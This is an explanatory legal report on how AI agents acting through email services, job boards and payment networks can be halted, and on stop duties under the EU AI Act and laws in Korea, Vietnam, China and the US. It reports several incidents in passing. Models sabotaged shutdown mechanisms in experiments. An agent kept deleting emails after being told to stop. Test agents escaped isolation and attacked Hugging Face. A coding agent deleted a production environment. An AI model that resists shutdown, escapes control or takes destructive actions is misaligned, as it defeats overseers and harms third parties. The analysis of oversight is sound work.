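# Legal stop requirements for AI agents that act through other companies' systems

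## How an agent acts through other companies' systems

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions over several steps with little human involvement. An agent can send an email that a chatbot would only draft. Vendors sell agents that fill in forms and place orders on websites, and agents that do routine work in sales, customer support and human resources. Some laws require that a person be able to oversee or halt such a system. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires a stop function in systems it classifies as high-risk, including systems used in recruitment. South Korea and Vietnam also have provisions on halting AI systems. A stop duty is a legal obligation to halt a system or to make halting it possible.

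An agent usually works through systems that belong to other companies, such as job boards, email services, payment networks and cloud servers. The deployer, the organisation that uses the agent under its own authority, does not control these systems. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) argues that existing halting provisions assume a system can be stopped at a single place. He counts at least six such places for an agent, and a halt at any one of them leaves something running. What a stop duty can achieve therefore depends on which company runs each part.

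### From the model to the outside service

An agent contains a model, the trained network that produces the next instruction. The model cannot act by itself. The agent program, which is ordinary software, calls the model, holds the passwords and carries out the instructions. Engineers often call this program the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, lists several of the harness's jobs, including choosing what information reaches the model, recording the task's progress, and converting the model's output into operations such as web requests, browser clicks or commands to a computer.

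A hypothetical firm uses an AI agent for recruitment. The agent screens applicants, posts and pays for adverts on a job board, and emails candidates. The agent program runs on a cloud server that the firm rents. Another company, the model provider, owns and runs the model and sells access to it. The job board, the email service and the payment firms are outside services that the agent acts on but the firm does not control.

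Sending one rejection email involves all of these parts. The agent program sends the model the applicant's file, a description of the available tools and the format for requesting each one. The model returns a structured request, essentially the name of the email tool followed by an address and a text. No email has been sent at this point. The program attaches a credential (the password, key or token that lets it use the firm's email account) and passes the message to the email service. The service checks the credential, accepts the message and puts it in a queue. The program then reports the outcome to the model and gets the next step, and the loop continues until the model returns something other than a tool request. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "The model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI's *function calling* guide describes the same division, in which the customer's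 code takes the actions that the model suggests.

A few tools, including web search and code execution, are an exception because Anthropic runs them on its own servers. A single customer request can trigger several searches there before an answer comes back, without the customer's program taking part. For these tools, the model provider also does the agent program's work, so a deployer who wants to halt them midway depends on the provider.

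Perez's legal conclusion is that whether anyone can halt an agent depends largely on what the agent program has permission to do and who controls those permissions. The program is conventional software, so conventional measures work on it. Cancelling the credential, closing the account or cutting the connection makes the request fail, whatever the model produces.

Telling the model to stop is a much weaker measure. By February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, had connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her inbox and told it to seek approval before acting. By her account, summarised in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), that instruction was lost when the software condensed a long conversation, and the agent began deleting her emails. She repeatedly told it to stop, but it continued. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post that Willison (2026)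 reproduces. She had to run to the computer that hosted the agent and terminate it. Her messages had only given the model more text to process, whereas terminating the program removed the one component that could turn the model's output into deletions.

Firmer wording does not reliably help. Perez reviews experiments in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a task and a shutdown mechanism that could interrupt it. Some models sabotaged the mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told to allow shutdown. Most resisted more often when that instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above anything a user types. The setups were contrived, and Perez takes the results as proof that the behaviour is possible, not that it is common. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) gives an engineering reason for the same caution: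 guidance written for the model is context, not an enforced permission rule, so a mandatory check has to sit in software outside the model's discretion.

### Who runs which part

The invented firm's dependence on another company's model is typical. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented thirty widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Nearly all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Apart from the leading AI laboratories and some Chinese developers, the companies selling the agents did not run the models themselves. Even OpenAI, which controls both the model and the surrounding program in its ChatGPT Agent, has only limited control over what happens at external tools.

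Twenty of the thirty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four agents, Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n, had none, although they run autonomously. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and correspondence and did not test the products, so some agents may have undocumented stop functions, but these would be of little use to an overseer who cannot find them in the manual.

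The person with the stop button also needs to know enough to use it. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop of thirty experts held in Valencia in March 2026. They argue that effective oversight needs the power to intervene, access to the relevant facts, authority to act and a procedure to follow. Agents make all four harder to achieve, partly because the logs may belong to another company. The overseer at the recruitment firm can see what the agent program requested, but the record of which emails were sent is at the email service.

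### The six stop sites

A stop site is a place in the chain where someone can halt the agent. The table below lists the six that Perez identifies.

| Stop site | Who usually controls it | What a halt achieves | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | No new output | Instructions already issued, which the program may still carry out |
| Interfaces to tools and services | Deployer | The program loses that tool | The program, which may retry, substitute another tool or find another route |
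| The program's server | Deployer or cloud operator | The program stops on that machine | Tool calls already issued; the program may also start again elsewhere |
| The model's servers | Model provider | The model answers no requests | The program, with its tool calls already issued |
| Compute hardware (the processors) | Chip maker or regulator | No access to the processors | Processors already in use, since export controls govern acquisition and not operation |
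| Power supply | Utility or data centre | The local equipment goes dead | Every effect outside that equipment |

The model provider controls both the model and its servers. It can refuse output to one customer, or it can shut down servers that many customers use. Neither action stops the agent program, which may soon have another model to use. Nine of the thirty agents that Staufer and colleagues examined let customers choose among several providers' models, so a customer cut off by one provider could switch to another.

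Cutting a tool connection is the most selective way to halt an agent and probably the easiest to bypass. If the recruitment agent loses its direct link to the job board, the program may try to make the same posting through a web browser. Shutting down the program's server is closer to what most people imagine a stop button does, but a second copy of the program with the same credentials can continue the work on another machine.

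Hardware and power controls are imprecise ways to stop an agent. A chip maker cannot easily single out one firm's recruitment agent. Researchers have proposed processors that work only while they hold a valid licence, which must be renewed periodically, but Perez found no law in force that addresses this layer. Cutting the power can also corrupt the logs that would show what the agent had done.

Perez does not present the six sites as a complete list. In July 2026, some 1,200 OpenAI agents under test exchanged messages through a shared repository of software components, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. Perez counts that channel as a further site. The list also omits the outside service itself, since it covers the firm's connection to the email service but not the email service's own queue. For a deployer whose agent works mainly on other companies' platforms,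 this omission matters more than anything about chips or electricity.

### Pending actions and completed effects

Perez describes what every halt leaves behind: "Pending actions continue; completed changes remain." A pending action is one that the agent has requested but an outside service has not finished. Someone may still be able to cancel it if the service cooperates in time. A completed change, such as a delivered message or a received payment, cannot be cancelled and can be repaired only by a new act, such as a correction or a refund.

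Whether work at an outside service stops when the agent is stopped depends on technical details that the overseer never sees. Twenty of the thirty agents in the Index support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. For a single request over a web connection, the protocol says the service must treat a dropped connection as a cancellation. The service should then stop work, but it may continue if it cannot cancel the request, and the signal may arrive after the work is done. Long jobs follow different rules, under a feature called *Tasks*. The service gives the agent program an identifier for the job and keeps the job on its own side, so the job survives a lost connection or a crash. The program can ask for cancellation, but the service "is not obligated to stop the work."

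Shutting down the program's server therefore cancels a short request that is under way but leaves a long task running. It also stops the software that would have sent the cancellation request for that task. To cancel the task, someone at the firm then needs its identifier and a working credential, and the program may have stored both on the server that was just shut down.

Now return to the invented recruitment firm. The agent has been working through 400 rejection emails and buying adverts at €250 each. At 10:00 the overseer, the employee responsible for watching it, presses stop. Assume that the button works and the agent program halts at once. This is the position at that moment:

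| What the agent has set going | Where it stands at 10:00 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 60 rejection emails | Gone out to candidates | Completed |
| 340 rejection emails | Queued at the email service | Pending |
| Card payments for nine adverts, €2,250 in all | Authorised, not yet collected | Pending |
| Instant transfers for three adverts, €750 in all | Money received | Completed |
| An hourly posting task | Stored at the job board | Pending, and recurring |
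| An access token | Valid until 10:45 | Neither: a permission still open |

Unlike the queued emails, which run out after 340, the hourly task has no natural end. The job board will keep producing new posts every hour on its own machines, with no further call to the model or the agent program. The access token is a temporary credential rather than an action, but it can let new actions through for another 45 minutes. If a second copy of the program is running somewhere, or the first one restarts, its requests will look as valid at 10:30 as they did at 9:30.

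None of the six halts empties the email queue. If the model provider had cut the firm off at 10:00, the agent would have written no more letters, but the 340 already queued would still go out. A power cut at the cloud operator's data centre would also leave them in the queue, and might destroy the firm's record of which 60 candidates had already been sent letters. The email service can hold the messages back, with or without a request from the firm. But it did not build the agent or choose to use it, and nobody there has seen the overseer press a stop button.

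The EU AI Act calls for a halt "in a safe state" but does not define the term. After a firm's agent program has stopped, an outside email service may still be sending the emails left in its queue. This raises the question of what the law requires to be stopped, and who must stop it.

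## What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act is a product-safety law that places duties on the companies that supply an AI system and the organisations that use it. Public authorities can give orders to both. An email service or job board has no duty under the Act to stop an agent's actions merely because another company's agent uses its system. Any requirement under the Act to empty the recruitment firm's email queue would therefore apply to the agent's provider or the firm itself. How far the Act requires this depends largely on one clause of Article 14, which will not apply to recruitment agents until 2 December 2027.

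### Which agents need a stop function

The Act has no separate category for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a compliance guide for companies that build agents, describes this as deliberate. The legislators defined AI systems by function so that the definition would not need rewriting each time the technology changed. An agent meets every part of that definition, which covers machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and produce outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments". The Act treats the model inside the agent as legally separate, with its own rules.

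Most of the Act's duties, including the stop function, apply only to high-risk systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that a system can be high-risk either because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or because its intended use falls within one of the eight areas listed in Annex III, which include employment. In its published answers on the Act, the European Commission gives placing targeted job adverts, filtering applications and evaluating candidates as examples of employment uses. These cover most of what the invented firm's agent does. A provider can sometimes avoid the high-risk classification for an Annex III use by showing that its system poses no significant risk, but Article 6(3) excludes systems that profile people from this exemption, and an agent that ranks applicants will almost always profile them.

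An agent that only buys office supplies is normally not on the list of high-risk uses. It may hold a company card, place orders on websites and email suppliers, so halting it is about as hard as halting the recruitment agent's advert purchases. Nannini and colleagues similarly conclude that accounting agents, which can trigger payments all day, are high-risk only if they assess someone's creditworthiness. The classification depends on what the agent is for and whom it affects, not on how hard it is to stop. Article 14 therefore doesn't require a stop function for the office-supplies agent.

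According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended law, a person who uses an AI system for purely personal, non-professional purposes has no deployer duties. The Act also exempts free and open-source systems unless someone markets them or puts them into service as high-risk systems, or they fall under its prohibitions or transparency rules. The Act would still apply to a firm that adapted an open-source agent such as OpenClaw to screen applicants, probably as both the agent's provider and its deployer. The invented firm bought its agent from a vendor, which is the provider.

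### When the duties take effect

The high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a month before that date, the EU postponed them by adopting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 13, 14, 20 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, such as recruitment agents, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

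Agents already on the market by then may stay exempt for much longer. If a provider has lawfully sold or put into service one unit of a system before the date, later units of the same type and model are exempt as long as the design stays the same. A vendor that launches a recruitment agent in November 2027 could still sell it in 2030 without a stop function. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

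A significant change to the design ends the exemption. Vendors often replace the model inside an agent, and the Digital Omnibus leaves open whether that counts as a significant change. There is a good case that it should, because the model determines what the agent attempts. Vendors will no doubt answer that the agent program, tools and purpose are unchanged.

The authorities' powers started earlier, with enforcement beginning on 2 August 2026 for general-purpose models, prohibited practices, transparency and staff training in AI, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Until December 2027, a national authority that finds a recruitment agent without a stop button has the power to issue orders, but it cannot base one on a breach of Article 14.

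### What the provider must supply

The European Commission's *Article 14*, part of an online edition of the Act consolidated to 27 July 2026, gives the current wording of the stop duty. A provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button "or a similar procedure". The overseers must also be able to decide not to use the system, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. The ability to stop must exist from the day the deployer receives the system, even if nothing has gone wrong.

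Article 14 does not require anyone to press the stop button. Perez lists other questions the clause leaves open, including who may stop the system and on what grounds, what happens if the system evades the stop, and who is responsible if no one acts in time.

A provider can meet the duty by building oversight measures into the system where that is technically feasible, by identifying measures for the deployer to carry out, or by doing both. The deployer's measures may matter more for an agent that works on other companies' platforms. The provider can build a button that halts the agent program, but only the deployer can arrange for an employee to have an administrator's login at the email service and know how to delete queued messages.

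Article 13(3)(d) requires the instructions for use to describe the oversight measures, and Article 26 requires the deployer to follow those instructions. If the instructions said to delete unsent messages from the deployer's email account after pressing stop, the deployer would be obliged to do so. This is the clearest way the Act reaches an agent's work in an outside service. If the instructions mention only the stop button, the deployer has much less reason to check what the agent has left in other services.

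The provider of a recruitment agent assesses its own system, so no independent body has to test the stop function before sale. The Digital Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the kinds of system an assessment body is competent to examine. Among the uses in Annex III, that list currently covers only biometric systems.

After sale, Article 20 of the Commission's edition also requires a provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately, and to tell the deployers. A vendor that hosts the agent program on its own servers can disable it for every customer at once, though emails already queued would still go out. Article 20 does not require the provider to clean up at outside services, so the notice to deployers may be the most useful part of the article for the firm.

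### What the deployer must do

Article 26 requires the firm to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the agent according to its instructions for use. An employee who can see the agent misbehaving but needs a manager's permission to halt it lacks the necessary authority.

The deployer must suspend use of the system if it has reason to consider that the system, used according to its instructions, may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product safety rules. After a serious incident, the deployer must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

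Many agent failures would not meet that test. If the recruitment agent buys the same €250 advert nine times, only the firm loses money, and Article 26 does not require it to suspend the agent. But the firm must suspend the agent if it has been rejecting applicants because of their age, since fundamental rights are then at stake.

It is uncertain whether "suspend the use" includes emptying the queue. The more natural meaning is that the firm stops giving the agent work, but the firm is arguably still using the agent as long as the agent's letters go out in the firm's name. The deployer usually has more access to an outside service than the provider does, because it is the service's customer and can log in, delete messages and cancel scheduled jobs. Article 26 does not mention any of this. It requires deployers to keep the system's logs for at least six months, but only logs "under their control",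 which are unlikely to include the email service's delivery record.

### What authorities can order

In the Commission's edition of the Act, Articles 79, 83 and 93 each set out a way for public authorities to issue an order, and Articles 80 to 82 set out the others.

| Article | Who acts | Trigger | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | National authority | It suspects a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and finds a breach of the Act | Correction, withdrawal or recall within 15 working days at most; if the operator fails to act, a provisional ban or restriction |
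| 80 | National authority | It suspects that a provider wrongly classed a listed system as not high-risk | An order to meet the high-risk rules |
| 81 | Commission | It doubts a national measure, or another member state objects to one | A decision on whether the measure is justified |
| 82 | National authority | A high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk | An order to remove the risk |
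| 83 | National authority | Formalities are missing, such as the CE safety mark, registration or technical documents | An order to correct this, then restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| 93 | Commission | It considers action on a general-purpose model necessary | A request to comply, reduce risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |

Withdrawing an AI system prevents further supply, but agents that customers already have can keep running. Recall is the closest thing in the Act to a power to stop those agents. Under Article 3(16), it covers getting the system back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling its use. For software that runs on a vendor's servers, a recall could amount to a remote shutdown for every customer.

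National authorities address their orders to the "relevant operator", which includes providers, deployers, importers and distributors. The email service is none of these in relation to the firm's agent. The EU's general market surveillance regulation lets authorities turn to third parties as a last resort against a serious risk, but that power concerns websites and apps where a company offers the product and was not designed for messages the product has sent.

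These procedures are also slow. In fifteen working days, or three weeks, the agent's hourly task at the job board would publish about 500 more posts. An authority may set a shorter deadline, but only after evaluating the system and finding a breach. According to a recital reproduced by Springlex, an online collection of EU law, the procedure covers only high-risk systems, prohibited systems and those that breach the transparency rules. The office-supplies agent would usually fall outside it too.

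If one company or corporate group makes both the agent and the model inside it, the Digital Omnibus transfers supervision of the provider from national authorities to the AI Office, a body within the Commission. The transfer excludes some uses, but not recruitment. A deployer outside that group stays under its national authority. One failing recruitment agent could therefore involve both the AI Office, which can order the vendor to disable it, and a national authority, which can act against the deployer. When a national authority asks the AI Office to act on such a system, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. If it acts, it can impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day of delay.

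Article 93 covers only the model. A model provider that ignores the Commission's request risks a fine. If the provider withdraws the model, the pending actions of every agent built on it still continue, as they do whenever a model is halted.

### Research and testing

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development work on an AI system or model before its release, but Article 2(8) excludes real-world testing from this exemption. A vendor that wants to try an unreleased recruitment agent on real applicants must follow separate rules, which the European Commission summarises in its Q&A. The vendor must submit a plan to the authority, and the plan is approved automatically if the authority does not object within 30 days. The test may last six months and can be extended once by the same period. Participants must give informed consent, and the outcomes must be reversible or possible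 to disregard. A test agent that sends real rejection letters would meet the requirement on outcomes only if the employer were ready to reconsider the rejected applicants.

The agent incidents of 2026 have led to dispute over the exemption. The OpenAI agents that exchanged messages in July were in an internal test of hacking ability, with reduced safeguards. They escaped the test environment onto the open internet, and about 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face noticed the break-in and ended it before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI took another four days to discover that the intruders were its own agents.

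As planned, that test looks like exempt research. One can argue that it became real-world testing, and lost the exemption, once the agents were attacking another company's live systems. But the Act defines real-world testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that it complies with the rules. An accidental escape does not fit that definition, so the wording favours the company, although the exemption's purpose supports the company's critics, since closed tests are presumably exempt because they stay closed. The exemption also ends at release, so a company that tests a model it already sells has a weaker claim to it.

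Even without the exemption, regulators would have had no stop duty to enforce for OpenAI's agents. Article 14 would not have applied, because hacking tests are not a listed high-risk use. The relevant rules would be those for the most advanced general-purpose models, whose providers must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

### Guidance and draft standards

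There is still very little official guidance on stopping agents. Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the AI Office had published nothing specifically about agents, and the Commission's help desk called its own thinking on them "only preliminary". The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which would cover the stop function. The Digital Omnibus sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on how the Act fits with other product laws, but no deadline for the guidelines on these articles.

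Technical standards may prove more important than guidelines, because a provider that follows a harmonised European standard is legally presumed to have a compliant system. The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, also covers logging and transparency. In early 2026 it was a confidential working document due for completion in the last quarter of the year, so Nannini and colleagues could describe its subject but not its requirements. They reason that any standard for Article 14 will have to address systems that take many steps without approval. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, are less sure of this. They urge the Commission to ensure that the drafting committee addresses agents explicitly, starting with how a provider can meet the oversight duties at all.

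### Two readings of "interrupt the system"

With so little guidance, providers have to interpret Article 14(4)(e) themselves. It may require only that the overseer can halt the provider's product, in which case a button that stops the agent program is enough. Or it may also cover actions the product has started elsewhere. In the recruitment firm's case at 10:00, only the second reading would cover the 340 emails, nine card payments and hourly posting task.

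The wording favours the narrow reading. Article 14 requires "the system" to come to a halt, and the Act's definition separates a system from the environments its outputs influence. A different clause of Article 14 covers disregarding, overriding or reversing outputs. The article also calls for the provider to build measures into the AI system, and a vendor cannot build anything into another company's email service. The testing rules expressly call for outcomes that people can reverse or disregard, but the stop clause contains no equivalent guarantee. A breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover, and a court would hesitate to impose such a fine over a queue the provider could not control.

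The purpose of the article favours the wide reading. Under Article 14(2), human oversight exists to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Halting a program after it has written a rejection letter does nothing for an applicant who was turned down because of a disability. Recital 73, which explains the article, says systems should be designed so that people can address their impacts over the whole lifecycle, although it also refers simply to stopping a system that does not perform as intended. The requirement to halt "in a safe state" would add little if any halt of the program were enough. Most of an agent's output also consists of actions, so an overseer who cannot call back a queued email cannot really reverse the output.

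A position between the two fits the article best. The duty to halt covers the product, including every command the product can still give. If the agent program queued the emails through a service that accepts cancellations, it can usually cancel them over the same connection. A stop procedure could send those cancellations first, then revoke the agent's credentials, and shut the program down last. The phrase "similar procedure" is broad enough to cover this sequence, and a vendor that offers only an abrupt shutdown has omitted a feature it could have built. If the outside service can't cancel the emails or refuses to, the vendor only has to explain in the instructions what will continue and what the deployer can do about it. The qualifiers "appropriate and proportionate" and "when technically feasible" support that limit.

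On this view, the provider must use the means it has but does not have to guarantee that the email service will comply. No court has ruled on this point because the article does not yet apply.

### Whether Article 14 suits agents at all

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act is based on the unstated assumption that AI systems have clear boundaries, stable risks and well-defined roles for the companies involved, and that agents fit none of these assumptions well. In their shorter article, Gardhouse and Oueslati apply this criticism to oversight. The Act's approach depends on people being able to understand what a system is doing and to halt or reverse it, but an agent may act too fast for that, and some of its orders and transactions may be impossible to undo. They also object that Article 14 relies on human attention, when control over agents depends more on technical tools such as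 automatic logging and the detection of unusual behaviour.

One of their examples is Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, which deleted a live production environment in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour regional outage of Amazon's cloud service. The criticism is persuasive for effects that have already occurred, as in this case. It is less persuasive for Article 14 as a whole, because Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to match the system's autonomy and context of use, and does not limit providers to a stop button and an employee monitoring the system.

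Nannini and colleagues advise providers to begin with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. They also recommend setting limits on the agent's permissions outside the model. For the recruitment agent, such an inventory would have shown the email queue, the card payments and the hourly task before the firm switched the agent on. The provider could then make the agent program hold irreversible actions, such as instant transfers and rejection letters, until a person approves them.

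Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. They expect providers to change their agents to comply, and to keep some of them off the EU market. Gardhouse and colleagues instead want lawmakers to adapt the rules to agents.

An overseer who must approve 400 rejection letters one by one will soon approve them without reading, and Article 14 warns of the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that checking each action defeats the purpose of using an agent, while reviewing broad patterns afterwards comes too late for some harms. They propose that people set the agent's rules in advance, including when it must hand a decision back to a person, which they think arguably counts as oversight under Article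 14.

For the recruitment firm, one such rule could be that the agent program hands over at most 20 letters at a time and waits for the email service to send them before handing over more. The rest would stay in the program's own queue, where the stop button works. Pressing it at 10:00 would then have left at most 20 letters pending at the email service instead of 340.

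## Shutdown laws and government orders outside the EU

Few AI laws require that someone be able to stop a system. Perez surveyed forty instruments that govern AI and found a binding stop requirement in seven. Three of the seven provide a way to stop a system in operation: the EU AI Act, South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. The other four provide for halting a service or ending a customer's right to use a system. None of the seven expressly gives an email service or a job board a role in stopping another company's agent.

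### How Perez counted

Perez included national, regional and international instruments mainly meant to govern AI, along with technical standards and company safety policies. A provision counted if it let an authority order the interruption of a system or service, or required a company to interrupt one or make interruption possible. The other thirty-three instruments either don't mention halting or mention it without legal force. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework calls for mechanisms to deactivate a system that departs from its intended use, but the framework is voluntary.

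The ratio of seven in forty somewhat exaggerates the scarcity. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, all addressing users in distress. Counting them as one entry would make the ratio seven in twenty-eight. Perez also left out laws regulating older activities that now involve AI, and some of those contain real stop powers. Texas law, for example, requires a state department to suspend, revoke or restrict the authorisation of an automated vehicle that is not in safe operational condition.

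Perez also excluded measures against a single user, such as suspending one customer's account, because the system keeps running for everybody else. That makes sense in a study of how to stop AI systems. But this exclusion matters more to deployers than the previous one, because a firm whose agent depends on the suspended account can no longer use the model.

In July 2026 Perez found no binding AI statute in eight of the countries he checked, including the United Kingdom, Canada and India. Japan has an AI law, but it contains no power to halt anything. Company policies do little to make up for this. The policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cover delaying a model's development or release, but not stopping a model already in use. Microsoft's 2022 standard for its own developers is more practical because it requires them to describe how to roll a system back or turn features off,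 and how long each step takes to reach every endpoint.

The six binding laws outside the EU differ in what sets them off and in what they halt.

| Law | Who carries out the halt | Trigger | What stops | Role for outside services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, Informatization Act, Art. 60 | Developer, user or service provider, at a government agency's request | Imminent harm to life or body | The system | None stated |
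| South Korea, AI Act, Art. 40 | AI business operator, on the minister's order | A breach that an investigation has confirmed | Possibly the offer of the system | None |
| Vietnam, AI Law, Art. 12 | Developer or provider, alone or on an agency's order | A serious incident | The system | None |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Provider, alone or on a regulator's order | Illegal content, or refusal to correct it | The content, then the service | None |
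| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | Provider, alone or on a regulator's order | A major security threat, or refusal to correct a fault | The service | App stores must remove offending apps |
| California, AI Transparency Act | Provider, by revoking a licence | A licensee's removal of the labelling function | That licensee's use | None |

### South Korea and Vietnam

South Korea has had an emergency shutdown provision since 2020. Under Article 60 of the Informatization Act, the Minister of Science and ICT may publish minimum protection measures, including ways to shut a system down, and may recommend them to developers, users and service providers. The head of any central government agency may ask one of those parties to activate the shutdown if necessary "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". The party must comply unless it has good cause to refuse.

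The second power is weak because it depends on a shutdown function that the first only recommends. A company that never built one has not breached Article 60 and could plausibly cite the missing function as good cause for refusing. Perez separately objects that every central agency holds the power and no dedicated institution supports it. He doubts that this arrangement could cope with an emergency.

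The article suits agents better in one respect, because an agency can address whoever uses the technology. Its request could therefore go to the deployer, which has the login at the email service and can empty the queue. But the harm must threaten life or body, so the article would cover a hospital's agent that was ordering the wrong drugs but not 340 unjustified rejection letters. An agency could address the email service only if the service also developed, used or provided "intelligent" technology, and the request would then more naturally concern the service's own AI than a customer's unsent messages.

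South Korea's newer AI Act, in force since 22 January 2026, adds no power to stop a running system. It requires operators to manage risks, respond to safety accidents and assign people to oversee high-impact AI. If an investigation confirms a breach, the minister may order the operator to stop or correct the breach, and may fine an operator that refuses. Perez counts this as a stop requirement because an operator might have to withdraw its system until the missing safeguards were in place. The legislature had created the emergency shutdown power more than five years earlier, but the newer Act mentions it only once, in a provision that funds research into how to implement it.

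Vietnam's law has applied since 1 March 2026. Of the national laws in his survey, Perez considers it the most complete in assigning responsibility for stopping a system. After a serious incident, developers and providers must promptly fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authority. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and "coordinate in the rectification process". State agencies may require a temporary suspension, a recall or a reassessment when necessary, even if the company has not failed to act.

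The deployer's duty to coordinate is the part most relevant to work an agent has left pending at an outside service. Suppose the recruitment agent caused a serious incident in Vietnam and its vendor suspended it. The firm could hardly claim to be helping with the rectification if it left the agent's letters waiting to be sent from its email account. The email service would have no matching duty, because it is not a developer, provider, deployer or user of the agent.

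Article 12 of Vietnam's law applies only after an incident, but Article 35 lets the authority act sooner against systems that were already running when the law took effect. These systems have twelve months to comply, or eighteen in healthcare, education and finance. During that period, the authority may have them suspended or shut down if it determines that they pose a risk of serious harm. The two articles do not give it this preventive power over newer systems.

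### China and the American states

China's rules are designed to control information. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, and correct the fault, for example by retraining the model. If the provider refuses or the circumstances are serious, regulators may order it to suspend the whole service.

Separating generation from transmission would be useful in a law about agents. At 10:00, for example, the recruitment agent had already generated its 340 queued letters but had not yet sent them. The Chinese duty, however, applies to illegal content and falls on the provider of the AI service, not on an email service that carries a customer's letters.

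The 2026 measures, in force since 15 July, govern AI services that interact in a human-like way. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit the service's functions or stop it, and store the records. No other law in Perez's survey specifies what a company must preserve when it stops a system. The measures also require app stores to refuse or remove offending apps, the closest any of the six laws comes to giving an independent platform a task. A store can prevent new downloads of an app but cannot recall what the app has already sent. Perez leaves the app-store rule out of his count because it concerns a retail channel rather than the service itself. A recruitment agent would probably fall outside these measures.

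In the United States, the only binding stop requirement that Perez found concerns labels on AI-generated content. California's AI Transparency Act, operative since 2 August 2026, requires providers to build these labels into their systems. If a provider learns that a licensee has modified a system so that it can no longer include the label, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. The state's Attorney General, a county counsel or a city attorney can ask a court to enforce this. The recruitment agent's hourly task would publish another 96 posts in those 96 hours. The rule also wouldn't apply if the agent kept buying unwanted adverts, as long as its labels worked.

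California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls. Neither law gives anyone the authority to interrupt the model. The companion-chatbot laws require operators to refer suicidal users to crisis services, but not to end the conversation.

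The federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. Executive Order 14,409, signed in June 2026, calls on officials to design a framework for early government access to advanced models, and states that the relevant section does not authorise mandatory licensing. On 29 September, the President and executives of six companies signed a White House accord that recommends four layers of controls and audits but has no provision for halting a system.

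### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in Congress would let a public authority halt an AI system in operation, which no American AI law now allows. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026 with one cosponsor, Representative Moran, and the House referred it to its Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

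The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) sets two thresholds. The technology must be an AI system developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at market cloud-computing prices. The company must offer it to others, for example through a hosted service, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates' revenue. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after, so the figures could change quickly.

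The invented recruitment firm is far below both figures and sells no AI. Its model provider may well exceed both. The definition also covers companies that run a system incorporating a covered model, so the agent's vendor could be covered if it were a very large software company selling agents built on another laboratory's model. A small recruitment-software vendor could not be covered.

The Secretary would have to make rules requiring covered companies to maintain the ability to do four things:

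- stop inference, which means stopping the model from producing output
- terminate users' access to the technology
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that poses a risk of a covered incident, or of a breach of the law or the terms of service
- shut the technology down

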